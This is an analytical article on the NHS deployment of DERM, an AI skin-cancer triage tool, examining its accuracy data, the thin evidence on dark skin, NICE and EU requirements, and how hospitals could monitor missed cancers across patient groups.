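A family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which is supposed to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the top layer of the skin), actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign. It picks the most serious label whose threshold the lesion reaches, even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. If DERM labels all the patient's lesions benign, the hospital can discharge the patient with advice to watch for changes. A dermatologist reviews the pictures of everyone else.

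DERM doesn't assess acral lesions (those on the palms or soles or under the nails) or lesions wider than 15 mm. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for these or other reasons, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. DERM therefore can't help find acral melanomas, but it shouldn't wrongly discharge patients who have them, because patients with ineligible lesions go to a dermatologist.

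A missed cancer does more harm when DERM discharges patients autonomously, because nobody may look at the lesion again until the patient comes back. When a tool only advises, a doctor also sees the lesion and may biopsy it despite a negative call. A false alarm from DERM does less harm than usual, because a dermatologist first reviews the pictures, at a cost NICE puts at £8.20. One missed cancer should therefore be weighted as equal to many more false alarms than it would be for a tool whose positive calls lead straight to a biopsy.

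Discharged patients will care most about negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct. According to Stanciuc, Skin Analytics puts DERM's negative predictive value at 99.5% and its sensitivity at about 98%. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so discharging everyone unseen would be right about 94% of the time, which makes the 99.5% less impressive. In a group where one lesion in 200 is cancer, discharging everyone would be right 99.5% of the time, so a high negative predictive value on dark skin wouldn't show that DERM finds cancers there.

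### Results from Birmingham and West Suffolk

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports how DERM performed at two NHS trusts from July 2021 to October 2022. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics. The company replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022.

| Version and trust | Cancers labelled as cancer | Melanomas labelled as melanoma | Benign lesions cleared |
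|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 133 of 140 | 1,408 of 2,851 (49.4%) |
| A, West Suffolk | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 32 of 33 | 153 of 376 (40.7%) |
| B, Birmingham | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 58 of 58 | 1,333 of 1,815 (73.4%) |
| B, West Suffolk | 68 of 68 (100%) | 18 of 18 | 276 of 394 (70.1%) |

Version B labelled the two remaining Birmingham cancers as carcinoma in situ, which also leads to a referral. It therefore referred all 248 known cancers, a sensitivity of 100% (confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

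The update seems to have made DERM worse at catching lesions that are not yet cancer or not yet invasive. Version B classified 123 of 770 carcinomas in situ, actinic keratoses and atypical moles as benign (16%), compared with at most 11% for version A. These lesions are much less urgent than a melanoma, but some turn into invasive cancer.

At this stage, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics still checked every patient DERM marked for discharge, a step called a second read. Under version A, the dermatologists sent 583 of 1,561 patients on to the hospital, and 12 turned out to have skin cancer. Under version B, they sent on 734 of 1,783, and none had skin cancer.

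If version A had acted alone, it would have missed one cancer for about every 129 patients without a known cancer whom it spared a hospital review. At £8.20 per review, that saves roughly £1,060 per missed cancer. The dermatologists' time is worth more than the fee if other patients are waiting for it, but this is still a poor trade. Version B performed much better, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions.

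### Two cancers on dark skin

There is very little evidence for that conclusion in patients with dark skin. DERM assessed 159 lesions on skin types V and VI, and 94 of them had a final diagnosis. Those 94 included one basal cell carcinoma, one carcinoma in situ and one actinic keratosis, and DERM referred all three. Another three were atypical moles awaiting a face-to-face examination. The other 88 were benign, and DERM cleared 39 of those.

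DERM found both of the cancers on dark skin in the study, which gives a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval of 34% to 100%. A program that finds only half of all cancers would have a one-in-four chance of finding both. Neither cancer was a melanoma or a squamous cell carcinoma, so the study can't show whether DERM finds the most dangerous skin cancers on dark skin.

The 88 benign lesions are better evidence, and they suggest a gap. Version B, which cleared far more benign lesions than version A, assessed 64 of the 94 lesions. At the overall rate for each version and trust, DERM would have cleared about 57 of the 88 benign lesions on types V and VI, or 65%. It cleared 44%, with an interval of 34% to 55%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

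DERM may give higher scores to lesions on dark skin, which would also help it find cancers there. Or the benign lesions may have been types that are harder to tell from cancer. The patients whose skin type was recorded may also be unrepresentative, since recording it was optional and staff left it out for 44% of all lesions in the study. Whatever the cause, the harm is limited because a dermatologist reviews the lesions DERM doesn't clear. But patients with dark skin were less likely to get the quick all-clear that is DERM's main benefit.

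Skin Analytics says on its website that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed on skin types V and VI since 2020, but doesn't say how many there were. If DERM found 10 out of 10, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would start at 72%, compared with 96% for 100 out of 100. The company says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers in all. Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, so if DERM's patients are similar, fewer than about 125 of those cancers were in these patients. That could be enough for a useful estimate, and the company could settle much of the argument by publishing the counts for each type of cancer.

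NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* also describes DERM's performance on black and brown skin as similar to its performance in the broader population. The specificity at Birmingham and West Suffolk doesn't support that. Skin Analytics has been more careful elsewhere. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (March 2025) reports the company's statement that it has mainly evaluated DERM on skin types I to IV, and that doctors should therefore use it with caution on other skin types.

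### What NICE asks for

In May 2025, NICE said the NHS could use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Its committee had at first recommended only further research. In one of the studies it considered, DERM had a sensitivity of 94% (interval 85% to 98%), compared with 97% (89% to 99.5%) for dermatologists working from pictures. NICE concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but acknowledged that the study hadn't tested for equivalence. The intervals are wide enough that the true sensitivities could differ by several percentage points in either direction.

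For people with black or brown skin, NICE recommends a second read for the whole three years. This is a mild form of the selective deployment that Vandersluis and Savulescu defend, since DERM still assesses these patients but a person checks each case before discharge. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the recommendation as "guidance only", which hospitals can consider locally. The company's software can automatically send a clinician the cases of patients with skin types V and VI whom DERM would otherwise discharge, typically 2% to 4% of all patients. The company charges £17 for a second read, so following NICE's advice would add 34p to 68p to the average cost per patient.

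The safeguard depends on staff recording skin type. In the first ten months at Birmingham, they didn't record it for 63% of lesions. At West Suffolk, they failed to record it for only one lesion in 1,351, so nearly complete records are possible.

NICE updated its evidence requirements for DERM in March 2026 without changing its recommendations. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) still lists accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential, so NICE won't recommend DERM for routine use without that evidence. The other essential item is DERM's effect on workload, costs and waiting times. NICE used to require a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from pictures, but now treats it as supporting evidence. NICE also wants data on DERM both acting alone and with a second read.

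The earlier plan said researchers should ideally measure skin tone by spectrophotometry, which NICE preferred because it measures skin pigment more accurately. The new plan lists Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale. This makes the data easier to collect but again allows labelling errors.

The plan doesn't set a minimum sensitivity for types V and VI or say how many cancers would be enough. Without such a number, NICE's evidence in 2028 could be another perfect score based on a handful of carcinomas. The evidence is also hard to collect because the biopsy results belong to the hospitals. Skin Analytics tells hospitals that it alone has a duty to generate evidence and that they don't have to take part, but it offers them a discount of £2.30 per referral if they share the results.

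### European Union rules

DERM's certificate for autonomous use is a class III CE mark, so the company also has to follow the EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation requires makers of class III devices to keep collecting data after sale and to update a safety report at least once a year. The report must describe the people on whom doctors use the device. The regulation doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any patient group.

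The EU's AI Act covers patient groups in more detail. It treats a medical device as high-risk if the device contains AI and needs approval from an outside body. The manufacturer of a high-risk device must use data that adequately represent the people the device is for, and examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the device performs for specific groups. But the Act doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or require equal sensitivity across groups either.

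The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check which date is in force.

### What a hospital can track

The quickest figure to collect is the share of patients in each group whom DERM refers to a dermatologist. It needs no biopsies, so a hospital can check it every week. A sudden change may mean a problem with the equipment. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, a routine audit found that staff had taken some pictures with an unapproved lens. But a higher referral rate in one group could come from either more cancers or more false alarms.

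Precision takes longer to measure, because dermatologists first have to diagnose the referred lesions, and it can mislead. When Birmingham moved from version A of DERM to version B, sensitivity and specificity for cancer both improved, but precision, the share of lesions labelled as cancer that were cancer, fell from 25% to 17%. A hospital that tracked only precision would have concluded that the update had made DERM worse. Precision fell because the share of cancers among the lesions dropped from 16% to 7%, perhaps because more of the later patients were still waiting for biopsy results. If that share had stayed at 16%, precision would have risen to about 35%. A hospital should therefore report each group's share of cancers next to its precision.

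Missed cancers matter most and are the hardest to count. Thomas and colleagues counted a missed cancer only when a discharged patient came back within six months with the same lesion and turned out to have cancer. They found none for either version and reported a sensitivity of 100% for the service as a whole.

That time limit can change the result. Before July 2021, four patients at Birmingham had gone through the pathway twice and been diagnosed with cancer the second time. Only one, who had a melanoma, had returned within six months. DERM hadn't caused these delays, since it had either referred the lesions or not assessed them. With a longer limit, all four would have counted as missed. But a lesion may have been harmless at the first visit and become cancer later, so a very long limit would also count cancers that nobody could have found the first time.

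Patients may also go to a different hospital. NICE suggests using England's national cancer registry, which would pick up cancers diagnosed elsewhere. To compare groups, the hospital would have to link the registry to its own list of discharged patients and their skin types.

### Discharged lesions that nobody biopsies

Even a registry can't include a cancer that nobody has diagnosed. Doctors diagnose a referred lesion within weeks, but a cancer in a discharged lesion may go undiagnosed for years, so measured sensitivity is higher than true sensitivity. The same verification bias affects test sets, but after deployment the classifier's output determines which lesions doctors examine.

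The bias can also hide a gap between groups if some patients are less likely to come back. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers on lighter skin and 70% on darker skin:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 200 | 20 |
| Referred | 180 | 14 |
| Discharged | 20 | 6 |
| Discharged, diagnosed later | 16 | 1 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Measured sensitivity | 180 of 196 (92%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

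The program misses three times as large a share of cancers on darker skin as on lighter skin, yet the hospital's figures show no gap. Poor access to care, or the belief that people with dark skin don't get skin cancer, could produce this pattern.

Thomas and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to biopsy every harmless-looking mole. A hospital could instead invite a random sample of discharged patients to see a dermatologist, with extra patients from small groups. To show that fewer than 0.5% of discharged patients in a group have cancer, dermatologists would need to examine about 765 of them and find no cancer.

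The second read that NICE advises also helps with monitoring. If hospitals follow the advice, someone will check every discharge for skin types V and VI, while nobody checks discharges for lighter skin at sites where DERM works autonomously. A hospital should record DERM's decision before the second read so that it can measure DERM's performance both alone and combined with the second reader's. However, the second reader works from the same kind of pictures as DERM and may miss the same cancers.

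Thomas and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could drop the second read once a program has met its overall sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. But if DERM had missed both cancers on skin types V and VI, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. NHS England sets an even vaguer condition, letting a site move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". A better rule would require a minimum number of cancers in each group before the second read ends for that group.

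Their advice to investigate individual mistakes is more useful for small groups. After each missed cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert review the pictures and the biopsy report to find out what went wrong. They might conclude that DERM should never have assessed the lesion, that the lesion looked unusual, or that the program failed. One missed melanoma on dark skin isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but reviewing it can reveal a fault that affects other patients.

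### Phone apps

People who use a skin-cancer app at home usually have none of these safeguards. Northwestern Medicine researchers tested ten apps on photographs of lesions from nearly 200 patients in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. None met the study's accuracy benchmarks both for flagging lesions that could be cancer and for ruling out benign ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

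One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas in a study. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity for melanomas like these is unlikely to be above 16%. The dermatologist Angela Lamb, who didn't take part in the study, told ABC that such apps can give "false reassurance or make you overly anxious".

ABC's account gives no results by skin type. Twenty melanomas would be too few to compare groups anyway, because even an equal split would leave ten in each. An older analysis of 43 apps, which Thomas and colleagues cite, found an average sensitivity of 28% and specificity of 81% for melanoma. An app that flagged 19% of lesions at random would have the same specificity and a sensitivity of 19%, so the average app was only slightly better than guessing.

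Regulated programs are also moving onto ordinary phones. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version certified for use on a standard smartphone. Changing how people take the pictures can shift a classifier's scores, so the company will need new results for each skin type. To get them, it must learn what happened to the patients afterwards. The maker of an app that works outside any health service usually has no biopsy results and no way to find out which of its reassured users later had cancer.
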